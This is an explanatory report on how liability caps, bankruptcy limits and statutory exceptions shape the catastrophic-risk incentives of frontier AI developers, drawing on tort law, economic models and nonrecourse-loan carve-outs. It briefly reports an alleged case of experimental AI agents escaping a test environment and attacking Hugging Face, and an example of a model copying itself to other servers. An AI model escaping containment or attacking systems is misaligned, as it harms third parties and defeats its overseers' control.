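# How limits on liability, and the exceptions to them, affect the catastrophic risks AI developers take

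## What limits the amount an AI developer would have to pay after a catastrophe?

A liability limit is anything that lets an injurer pay less than the cost of the harm it caused. The injurer may run out of money, or a contract or statute may protect it. Economists and lawyers have long studied these limits in lending, ordinary companies and hazardous industries, because a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. The same concern now applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their systems could contribute to harms that no company could pay for in full, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power grids.

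Laws that limit liability often contain exceptions, under which the injurer loses the protection and owes the full amount. Legislators considering limits for AI developers have to decide whether to include exceptions and what should trigger them.

### Tort law and its standards of fault

Tort law lets people who suffer harm claim money from whoever caused it, even if the two sides never had a contract. It compensates victims by moving their loss to the injurer. It also deters harm, because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to take precautions beforehand. A precaution is any costly step that lowers the probability or size of harm. For an AI developer, it could be isolating a test environment better, assigning more staff to watch running models, or delaying a release.

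How much a developer would owe depends on the legal standard a court applies. Under a negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the outcome. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an injurer is negligent if the precaution it left out would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $10 million improvement to a test environment would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The improvement would lower the expected harm by $50 million, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, and nobody knows the probabilities for frontier AI with much confidence.

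Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to products with manufacturing defects. A strictly liable developer that had paid for the better test environment would still owe the $5 billion if the accident happened.

Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a serious risk, and it is a worse fault than negligence. A developer may be negligent if it never considered how its models might escape a test, and reckless if it understood warnings that they might and carried on anyway. In many American states, courts can add punitive damages to compensation when the injurer was reckless, and contract clauses that excuse negligence usually do not excuse recklessness.

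### Four limits, and the problem of proof

A company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in assets and insurance releases a model, someone uses the model to start an epidemic, and a court puts the damage at $1 trillion. The victims would recover at most 4% of their losses, and less if other creditors had to be paid first. The developer's market value before the epidemic would overstate what it could pay, because investors would sell their shares on the news.

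If a judgment exceeded what a developer could pay, the victims could not normally collect the rest from its shareholders, who risk only what they invested. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $135 billion, after the two companies restructured their partnership in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). A judgment large enough to bankrupt OpenAI could wipe out that stake, but it would not reach Microsoft's other assets. The same rule protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. Courts set it aside only in unusual cases, such as when owners used the company to commit fraud.

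Incorporation does not protect people from liability for their own wrongs, and some plaintiffs are suing on that basis. In a June 2026 suit over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". Even if the claim succeeds, one person's fortune would add little to the compensation for a catastrophe. Personal liability would have a larger effect on executives' incentives.

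Contracts can also shift losses away from the company that supplies an AI system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, with the client. Such a term binds only those who agreed to it, and most victims of an epidemic or a power failure would not have signed a contract. A developer can still make its business customers promise to reimburse it for these victims' claims, but it can collect no more than a customer has. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would void contract clauses that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

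A statute can cap the amount an injurer owes or grant immunity, so that the injurer owes nothing for a class of harms. Some bills now before legislatures would protect frontier developers in one of these ways, with exceptions. For catastrophes, a statute matters more than a contract because it also binds people who have no contract with the developer.

A plaintiff who overcomes all four limits must still prove causation, which can act as a further limit. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Court documents show more than 270 messages between him and ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is responsible and says it only supplied factual information, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026). A plaintiff in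 such a case must show that without the chatbot the attack would probably not have happened or would have done less harm. The defendant can answer that the attacker had other sources of information, and that his own choice broke the chain of causation between the product and the deaths.

Catastrophic misuse would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a model's help raises the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack from 2 percent to 3 percent. If an attack then occurs, there is a one-in-three chance that it would not have happened without the model. Plaintiffs in American civil courts must show that causation is more likely than not, so they would lose every such case unless evidence about the particular attacker showed that the model probably made the difference. Without such evidence, the developer would pay nothing, although its model accounts for a third of the expected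 harm.

### What American law already exposes developers to

Where no special statute applies, ordinary state law governs an American developer's liability. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii lists the usual theories: defective design, failure to warn of known risks, negligent design, and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its CEO has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The state seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

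It is uncertain how far these theories would reach in a catastrophe. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, which determines whether strict product liability applies. For design defects, courts in many states ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at reasonable cost, a test close to negligence. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. The California Supreme Court did so in 2019, when businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak sued over lost income. A cyberattack that froze payments for a week might injure few people and damage little property, so this rule alone could spare the developer of the AI involved from paying for most of the losses.

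California's suit against OpenAI is the most prominent current attempt to apply existing law to the testing of frontier models. It concerns a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 November the state filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board. The state alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control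 of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

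Both of the state's claims rest on general law. One uses the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other uses the state's public nuisance statute. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. He also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but not damages. Compensation would be modest anyway, because by Hugging Face's account the agents reached five customer datasets in the break-in. Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same competition law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also seeks court orders and no damages.

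The penalties depend on how a judge counts violations. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if the judge counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, and $5 billion if the judge counted one for each of a million users who relied on a misleading statement about safety. Neither sum is based on the harm that the agents did or could have done. The suit may well make OpenAI more careful, through court orders and lost profits, but it cannot show whether a developer would pay for a catastrophe.

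### What European law adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even without proof of fault. The directive covers software, and one of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the second date from "after 9 December", which some accounts still give. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive.

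Under the new rules, neither a contract nor national law may reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, and Germany set its cap at 85 million euros. The new rules also lighten the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. If the claimant shows that the product was probably defective or probably caused the harm, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, and the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the damage, which matters if a criminal misuses a model.

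The directive leaves large gaps. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, not for other financial losses. Property and data used for professional purposes are largely excluded. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be attractive to a developer whose model fails in a way nobody had seen before, though member states may withhold it for specific categories of product. A developer is also not liable if it never marketed the product or put it into service, which would probably cover a repeat of the July break-in, since that involved experimental models. Hugging Face, as a company, could not claim under the directive anyway and would have to rely on national law, where it would usually need to prove fault. If a manufacturer goes bankrupt, the directive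 allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims from a separate fund, preferably without public money.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Recent incidents have revived the debate, including over who should be responsible for harm during testing, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

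### A comparison with lending

The owners of an AI developer could lose the company in a catastrophe, but usually nothing more. Borrowers with nonrecourse property loans are in a comparable position, because the lender can take the pledged property if they stop paying but cannot touch their other assets. Lenders protect themselves with carve-outs, which make the borrower or a guarantor personally liable for losses or for the whole debt after listed acts, such as fraud. The exceptions in some proposed AI laws work the same way, and decades of lending offer evidence on whether carve-outs change what borrowers do.

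## Why would a limit on liability lead a developer to take more catastrophic risk?

A developer that expects to pay for only a fraction of a catastrophe may reject a precaution that is well worth the money to society. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and most work on it starts from the model in Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

### The basic model

Suppose a developer spends x dollars a year on precaution. The probability that it causes a catastrophe that year is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. A catastrophe does harm L. Society's total cost is the precaution plus the expected harm:

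x + p(x)·L

The best level of precaution for society minimizes this sum. At that level, one more dollar of precaution lowers the expected harm by one dollar, so −p′(x)·L = 1, where −p′(x) is the drop in probability that one more dollar buys.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable, so that it owes L after any catastrophe it causes. Let A be the most it can lose, which is either its assets or a statutory cap, if the cap is lower. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, wrote the injurer's expected cost in this form:

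x + p(x)·min(L, A)

Here min(L, A) means the smaller of L and A. If A is at least as large as L, the developer's cost equals society's, and the developer chooses the right level of precaution. If A is smaller, the developer stops spending when −p′(x)·A = 1 and so takes too little precaution.

The gap can be large. For a $100 billion harm, spending another $1 million on prevention is worthwhile for society if it lowers the yearly probability by at least 0.001 percentage points. A developer with $20 billion to lose would want a reduction at least five times that size. If a cap limited its liability to $1 billion, it would want a reduction at least 100 times that size.

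Many precautions are single large purchases, such as a secure test facility. Suppose one costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of the $100 billion catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. This reduces expected harm by $500 million a year, for a net benefit to society of $200 million. But the developer with $20 billion reduces its expected liability by only $100 million, so it does not buy the facility. Under a $1 billion cap, that reduction falls to $5 million. A strictly liable developer would need at least $60 billion at stake for the facility to be worth its cost.

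A limit also affects whether a developer takes the risk at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. For an AI developer, the equivalent decision is whether to release a model. Suppose a release would earn $500 million a year and carry a 1 percent yearly chance of the $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society would be better off without the release. But because of the limit, the developer expects to pay only $200 million a year, so it releases the model.

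### Why rare and very large harms suit a limited developer

Once the harm exceeds the limit, any further harm costs the developer nothing. Suppose the $20 billion developer must choose between two ways of running its business. The first carries a 10 percent chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and the second a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion. The developer could pay the $2 billion in full, so its expected liability is $200 million. In the larger accident it would lose its entire $20 billion, and 1 percent of that is also $200 million. The developer is therefore indifferent between them, although the expected harm to society is $200 million from the first and $1 billion from the second. If the second earned even slightly more, the developer would choose it.

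A $1 billion cap would give the developer a reason to prefer the risk of the rare, enormous accident, because its expected liability would be $10 million for that accident and $100 million for the frequent, smaller one. Such a cap deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, so it poorly suits a law meant to deal with catastrophes.

Limits on liability also remove the reason to reduce the harm an accident does. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) separates precautions that make an accident less likely from those that reduce its harm. In one example, an injurer has assets of 100 and a 10 percent chance of an accident. If carelessness raises the harm from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but the injurer's expected liability stays at 10. If carelessness instead doubles the probability, expected liability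 doubles too. An injurer that expects an accident to bankrupt it therefore still has some reason to prevent accidents, but no reason to reduce the harm they do.

For AI developers, containment might mean keeping the ability to withdraw a model, or paying for a team that can respond within hours. Suppose such a team costs $10 million a year and would reduce the harm from an accident from $100 billion to $40 billion. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the team lowers the expected yearly harm by $600 million. A developer worth $20 billion would lose everything with or without the team, so the team saves it nothing. In Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's model, a developer would hire the team only if it had at least $41 billion to lose. They also find that an injurer may spend nothing on containment and more than the ideal amount on prevention. A large prevention budget is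 therefore weak evidence that a developer is prepared to contain an accident.

Much of the reason is that shareholders own whatever is left after the company pays what it owes, but don't have to cover any shortfall. A call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price, has a similar payoff. Its holder gains if the share price rises and loses only what they paid for the option if it falls, so a wider spread of possible share prices makes the option more valuable.

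Suppose that releasing a model early would raise the developer's value from $20 billion to $20.5 billion, with a 1 percent chance of the $100 billion catastrophe. The shareholders would have a 99 percent chance of owning a company worth $20.5 billion and a 1 percent chance of owning nothing, which on average is worth $295 million more to them than waiting. The victims' expected uncompensated loss would be $795 million, so the early release would benefit the shareholders but cost society $500 million on average.

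In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that a hazardous company can be a good investment even when its value to society is negative. They add that a limit on liability can make a company too large or too small, depending on the hazard. A small taxi firm may avoid buying another cab because accident victims could seize it. A company with a small chance of causing harm far above its value may instead grow too large, especially if the risk rises faster than its output. Their example is the 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. A frontier AI developer is more like the second company if its largest models carry most of the danger.

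### Negligence can work where strict liability fails

The results so far assume strict liability. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives injurers with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Precaution only makes a payment less likely under strict liability, but under negligence an injurer who meets the legal standard is not liable at all, so the benefit of precaution jumps at that point.

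Suppose courts would treat a developer as negligent if it skipped the $300 million test facility. For a developer with $40 billion to lose, the facility cuts expected liability under strict liability from $400 million to $200 million, a saving smaller than the facility's cost. Under negligence, the facility cuts expected liability from $400 million to zero, which is more than it costs. The table shows the saving for developers with different amounts at stake.

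| Most the developer can lose | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Buys the $300 million facility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Under both rules |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Only under negligence |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Under neither rule |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Under neither rule |

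The developer needs $60 billion at stake to take care under strict liability but only $30 billion under negligence. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives the general formula for the negligence threshold. It is the asset level at which meeting the standard costs as much as the injurer's best careless option, including expected liability. Below that level, the injurer is careless under either rule, so a cap below it makes negligence ineffective too.

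Negligence is also hard to prove for frontier AI, because a court has to know what reasonable care would have been for a kind of model that nobody had built before. The plaintiffs must also prove that the carelessness caused their loss. In the example, the facility would have prevented half of the catastrophes, so the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is exactly 50 percent, just short of "more likely than not". Unless the victims had better evidence about their accident, they would lose, and the developer would pay no damages for skipping the facility.

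Economists also disagree about how negligence and strict liability compare when precaution uses up money that could have gone to victims. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces the right level of precaution over a wider range of assets than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, instead finds greater precaution under strict liability.

A negligence rule does little to discourage a company from a dangerous activity that it carries out carefully. A developer that buys the test facility owes nothing for the remaining 0.5 percent risk, which amounts to $500 million a year in expected harm. So it would release a model that earned $400 million a year after the cost of the facility, even though society would lose $100 million a year on average. As Shavell points out, this happens even when the injurer has enough assets to pay in full. If the main danger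 comes from releasing a model at all, the advantage of negligence is smaller than it appears in the table.

### When victims pay for part of the precaution

Shavell's 1986 model treats precaution as effort, which does not reduce the money available to victims. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered precautions that an injurer has to buy. If the injurer goes bankrupt after an accident, every dollar it spent on precaution is a dollar the victims cannot collect, so the victims in effect pay for part of the precaution. Beard showed that an injurer facing bankruptcy may therefore take too little precaution or too much, and that a richer injurer is not always more careful.

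Miceli and Segerson express the effect in a short formula. An injurer that expects to go bankrupt after an accident spends up to the point where

−p′(x)·(A − x) = 1 − p(x)

The right-hand side is the real cost to the injurer of another dollar of precaution. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent, a dollar of precaution costs the injurer only 90 cents on average. The left-hand side is the benefit, which is smaller than society's because the injurer can lose only the assets it has left. Comparing this with society's condition shows that the injurer overspends when, at the level of precaution that is best for society, its remaining assets are more than a fraction 1 − p of the harm.

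With a 50 percent chance of an accident, an injurer would overspend if its remaining assets were worth more than half the harm. Catastrophes are much less likely, so the threshold is higher. With a 0.5 percent chance of $100 billion in harm, the developer would need about $99.5 billion left, far more than the $20 billion developer has. If it bought the test facility, the victims' share of the cost would be 0.5 percent of $300 million, or $1.5 million. That would lower the amount it would need at stake before buying the facility only from $60 billion to $59.7 billion.

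Shavell and Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, both observe that Beard's effect shrinks as the probability of harm falls. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that it would not offset the judgment-proof problem for catastrophic tail risks. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that the effect never leads to excessive spending on precautions that only reduce the size of the harm. They also show that it disappears when a statutory cap, instead of bankruptcy, limits what the injurer pays, because the injurer then owes the same amount however much it has spent on precaution. Beard's objection is correct, but it matters mainly for frequent accidents that cost about as much as the injurer owns.

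### Future profits and reputation

A more serious objection is that A can be far larger than the cash and equipment on a developer's balance sheet, because a catastrophe could also destroy the developer's future profits. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, for example, implied that the whole company was worth about $500 billion in October 2025. If such a company would bear all of a $100 billion judgment, the $300 million test facility saves it the full $500 million, so it buys the facility. Shavell allows for this in a footnote. If an injurer's gains are in money and victims can collect them, he adds the gains to its assets, and the injurer takes more precaution.

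The objection shows that an uncapped developer with valuable prospects may be careful about harms in the tens of billions of dollars. But it would still ignore part of any harm that exceeds its own value. A company worth $500 billion, for example, would count at most a quarter of a $2 trillion harm. The owners may also have less to lose than the share price suggests. A developer that is falling behind its competitors and running out of money has few future profits to protect, and a risky release may be its best chance of survival.

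Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends a cap for developers as part of a strict liability system with insurance. It argues that a cap adds little to the problem because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. That is true if the cap is close to the company's value, but a much lower cap does add to the problem, because owners lose the whole company in bankruptcy and keep most of it under a low cap. With a $1 billion cap, the $500 billion company from the earlier example would buy the test facility only if it expected a catastrophe to cost it $59 billion in lost business on top of the capped damages.

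Reputation might supply that $59 billion, but it puts less pressure on a company when the victims are not its customers. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt other people. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else, so the company loses revenue even without a lawsuit. But someone who catches an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped create it. Trout's example of a catastrophe that hurts people other than customers is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes.

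Business customers might still leave after such an event because they doubted the developer's competence or expected regulators to close it down. They might also leave its competitors. Trout describes a possible "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, that would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that prevented such an accident would pay the full cost of the precaution but share the benefit with its rivals.

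Competition can weaken a developer's incentive to avoid a catastrophe even when the developer would suffer the full loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Deployment goes safely with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each company loses D. A company faces the same expected loss, (1 − π)·D, whether it or its rival deploys first, so the loss cancels out when the company compares leading with following and has no effect on the race.

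If deployment costs I and the company that follows gets a share S of the market, the leader deploys once the market's value reaches

I / (π·(1 − 2S))

With a deployment cost of $1 billion, a 20 percent share for the follower and a 90 percent chance of safety, the threshold is about $1.85 billion. It is the same whether the catastrophe would cost each company $10 billion or $10 trillion. A penalty that only the leader pays does change the threshold. If the leader would also lose a $20 billion deposit in a catastrophe, it rises to about $5.6 billion.

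*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds that a penalty triggered by an existential catastrophe would be useless because nobody would be left to pay or collect it. It proposes an earlier trigger, such as deployment without an independent safety certificate. The cancellation depends on both companies suffering equally, which is plausible for human extinction but much less so for a cyberattack on a power grid. After a smaller catastrophe, the company responsible would normally face the lawsuits while its rival kept operating.

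More money at stake does not always reduce tail risk either. Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2011), in *Capital Regulation and Tail Risk*, study banks that can buy assets with a small chance of a very large loss. Banks must keep a minimum ratio of capital (the owners' own money) to assets. A bank just above the minimum avoids these assets because an ordinary bad year might put it in breach. Extra capital can remove that worry and lead the bank to take more tail risk. Developers face no such ratio today, but a rule requiring them to hold a minimum amount of money could have a similar effect if those with the largest surplus felt free to gamble it.

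### What managers and owners want

The model treats a company as one decision-maker that adds up expected dollars. In practice, managers make the decisions, and they often have more to lose than shareholders. An investor with shares in a hundred companies loses little if one fails, but an executive's career, savings and reputation may all depend on that company. The executive may also care about the people it could hurt. Managers may therefore take fewer risks than shareholders would like.

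Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, regard some of this caution as a drawback. They defend limited liability, under which shareholders can lose only what they invest, partly because it lets people spread their money over many companies. Investors who do this want managers to accept any project that is profitable on average, even if it might fail badly. If shareholders had to pay a company's debts themselves, managers would reject good projects as too dangerous. Investors can also push managers to accept such projects, because buyers can take over a company with a low share price and replace its managers.

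That defence works well for risks that fall on investors and lenders, who are paid to accept them. It works less well for accident victims, since a project may be profitable on average only because strangers bear the losses. Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge that some of these losses will go uncompensated, but argue that companies' incentives to buy insurance keep the amount small.

Shavell's model gives a reason to doubt that developers would fully insure against catastrophes. Full insurance against a 1 percent annual chance of $100 billion in harm would cost at least $1 billion a year. Without insurance, a developer with $20 billion would lose only $200 million a year on average, because it can't lose more than it has. The other $800 million of the premium would cover losses it would never have borne. A company that cares only about expected profit would not buy the policy, and a more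 cautious one might buy much less than full cover.

Reformers have proposed removing shareholders' protection instead. Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay a company's unpaid accident damages in proportion to their holdings. *Against Limited Liability* (2026) argues for a federal statute that would make those who control a company liable. Either change would greatly increase how much some owners of AI developers could lose. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that an owner could still escape part of a very large judgment through personal bankruptcy.

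Removing a limit does not correct managers' misjudgments of the danger. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in frontier AI because the industry is young and has many founders backed by venture capital. Suppose an executive believes that the probability of the $100 billion catastrophe is a tenth of its true level. The test facility would then appear to cut the probability from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, saving only $50 million even with unlimited liability, so the executive would refuse to spend $300 million on it. Shavell discusses safety regulation and the threat of prison for injurers who have too little money for liability to deter them adequately. Regulation does not rely on the company's own estimate of the danger, though the regulator would need a good estimate itself.

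### Giving up assets on purpose

So far the developer's assets have been treated as fixed, but owners can reduce what victims could take. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes New York taxi companies in the 1990s, whose main asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, so a victim who tried to seize one often found that a lender had the first claim to it. Large fleets also split into companies with two or three medallions each. In another example, the oil company Elf Aquitaine responded to a spill in the Gulf of Mexico by giving up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to American refineries.

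Che and Spier find that some secured borrowing, in which the lender has first claim on a particular asset, can make an owner more careful. In their example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will also earn $200 in cash. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and $18 worth of effort would cut its probability from 20 percent to 10 percent. If the lender has the first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. The owner stands to lose the $200 in an accident, so the effort saves the owner $20 on average, more than the $18 it costs. If accident victims had the first claim instead, the lender would charge about 11 percent interest to cover the risk. The owner would then have only $167 to lose, and the effort would save $16.70 on average, less than it costs.

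But the owner will not stop at borrowing $300. An owner who also borrows against the expected $200 and spends the money has nothing left to lose, and so no reason to make the effort. An AI developer's owners could do the same. If the $20 billion developer borrowed $15 billion against its data centres and paid the money to shareholders, a catastrophe would cost the owners only the remaining $5 billion. The test facility would then save them $25 million a year instead of $100 million. Che and Spier propose that a secured lender be repaid before accident victims only up to a fixed amount, which would be $300 in the taxi example.

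A developer that stripped itself of assets might lose more than it gained, since it needs money to train models, and customers and lenders may avoid a company that seems to have few assets. The danger is greatest when a developer can put a hazardous activity, such as testing experimental models, into a subsidiary with little money. Lenders face the same danger when a borrower takes value out of a mortgaged building, and they can write a carve-out against it into the loan. The victims of an AI catastrophe could not have negotiated such a term beforehand, so they would depend on general law or on an exception in a statute.

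## How do exceptions work in nonrecourse loans, and how far does the comparison hold?

Lenders have written carve-outs into nonrecourse mortgages since the mid-1980s, according to course materials from UT Law CLE, which trains practising lawyers. Borrowers have challenged many of them in court.

### How a nonrecourse mortgage works

Suppose an investor wants to buy an office building for $20 million. She sets up a company, which lawyers call a single-purpose entity, whose only business is to own the building. A bank lends the company $14 million, and she puts in the other $6 million. The company pledges the building as collateral, and the bank agrees to take only the building if the company stops paying. The bank wants the company to have no other business so that no other creditors have large claims on it and trouble elsewhere in the investor's affairs does not pull the building into another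 company's bankruptcy.

If the building's value rises to $25 million, the company can sell it, repay the bank and leave the investor with $11 million. If the value falls to $11 million, the company owes $3 million more than that, and the investor can let the bank take the building. She loses her $6 million, but the bank bears the other $3 million. If she had borrowed the money herself with full recourse, the bank could have demanded the $3 million from her.

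In effect, she has the right to sell the building to the bank for whatever the company still owes. Using that right while she could afford to keep paying is called a strategic default. She might not default as soon as the value drops below $14 million, because the rent may still cover the payments and the market may recover.

Banks charge for this right. *Recourse as shadow equity* (Glancy, Kurtzman and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial property loans from the largest American banks. Recourse loans had interest rate spreads about 0.2 percentage points lower than nonrecourse loans, and the banks lent almost 3 percentage points more of the property's value. On a $14 million loan, the difference in interest is about $28,000 a year. Recourse may be worth more than that to a bank, since banks probably insist on it more often with borrowers they distrust, who would pay higher rates anyway.

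### Carve-outs and the guaranty behind them

Once the building is worth less than the $14 million debt, the investor has little reason to look after it, because any recovery in its value up to that amount goes to the bank. She may be tempted to skip repairs, keep the rent or borrow more against the building. She could also have the company file for bankruptcy, which automatically halts a foreclosure. Mondaq's *Is It Me When CRE Loans Get Personal* notes that a distressed borrower with no personal liability has little to lose by filing.

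Carve-outs discourage these acts by making someone besides the company liable for them. Making only the company liable would do little, because it owns only the building. The bank therefore asks the investor, or a richer company in her group, for a guaranty, which is a promise to pay the company's debt. Lawyers call this a "springing" or "bad boy" guaranty because it takes effect only after a listed act.

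The wording determines how much the guarantor then owes, as FBT Gibbons' *Cherryland Mall and the Limits of “Non-Recourse” Carveouts* explains. Under a loss carve-out, the guarantor pays for the loss the act caused, and the rest of the loan stays nonrecourse. Under a full-recourse carve-out, the guarantor becomes liable for the whole loan. Lenders commonly use loss carve-outs for acts such as keeping rent that should have gone towards the building or the loan, and full-recourse carve-outs for fraud, voluntary bankruptcy, and selling or further mortgaging the building without consent. The lists vary, and some guaranties impose full recourse even for unpaid taxes or insurance premiums, according to CommercialSearch's *Understanding Bad Boy Carve-Outs in CRE Loans*.

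Suppose the building is worth $11 million and the investor keeps $200,000 of rent that belongs to the bank. Under a loss carve-out, she owes the $200,000. If the bank would catch her only half the time, she pays $100,000 on average and still comes out ahead. Under a full-recourse carve-out, she owes the whole $3 million shortfall, or $1.5 million on average, so keeping the rent is a bad bet even if the bank often misses it.

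The full-recourse penalty also grows as the building loses value and the investor's stake in it disappears. If the building were worth $16 million, a sale would repay the bank and the guaranty would cost her nothing, but she would have $2 million of her own in the building, which gives her a reason to look after it.

In 2016, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first concluded that such a guaranty turns a nonrecourse loan into a recourse loan for tax purposes, then reversed itself in a memorandum by one of its senior lawyers, Wilson (2016), *"Nonrecourse Carve-Out" Guarantee of a Partnership Liability*. According to Kramer Levin's *IRS Reverses Itself on Treatment of Bad Boy Guarantees*, the IRS reasoned that the listed acts are unlikely because they are against the economic interest of the borrower and the guarantor. This reasoning is based on incentives, not on a count of how often borrowers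 commit the acts.

### How triggers have fared in court

American courts have generally enforced carve-outs, and a survey of early cases published by the American Bankruptcy Institute found no court that had refused. In one Massachusetts case, *Blue Hills*, two developers received $2 million to settle a zoning dispute over a mortgaged property and moved the money to their own accounts without telling the lender. After the borrower defaulted, the court ordered them to pay more than $17 million, including the lender's legal costs. The carve-out worked as lenders intend, because developers who had taken value out of the collateral owed more than eight times what they took.

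American courts do not enforce contract terms that punish a breach with a sum out of proportion to the loss, and guarantors often argue that a full-recourse carve-out is such a penalty. In *Heller*, a 2002 case about a hotel in Orlando, the borrowers had allowed six new claims against the property without the lender's consent. The court rejected the penalty argument because the lender sought only the unpaid part of its loan. In *Prince George*, a partner in the borrower objected that the carve-out punished it for using its legal right to file for bankruptcy. The appeals court replied that the loan did not forbid the filing and that the partner had merely given up its exemption from liability.

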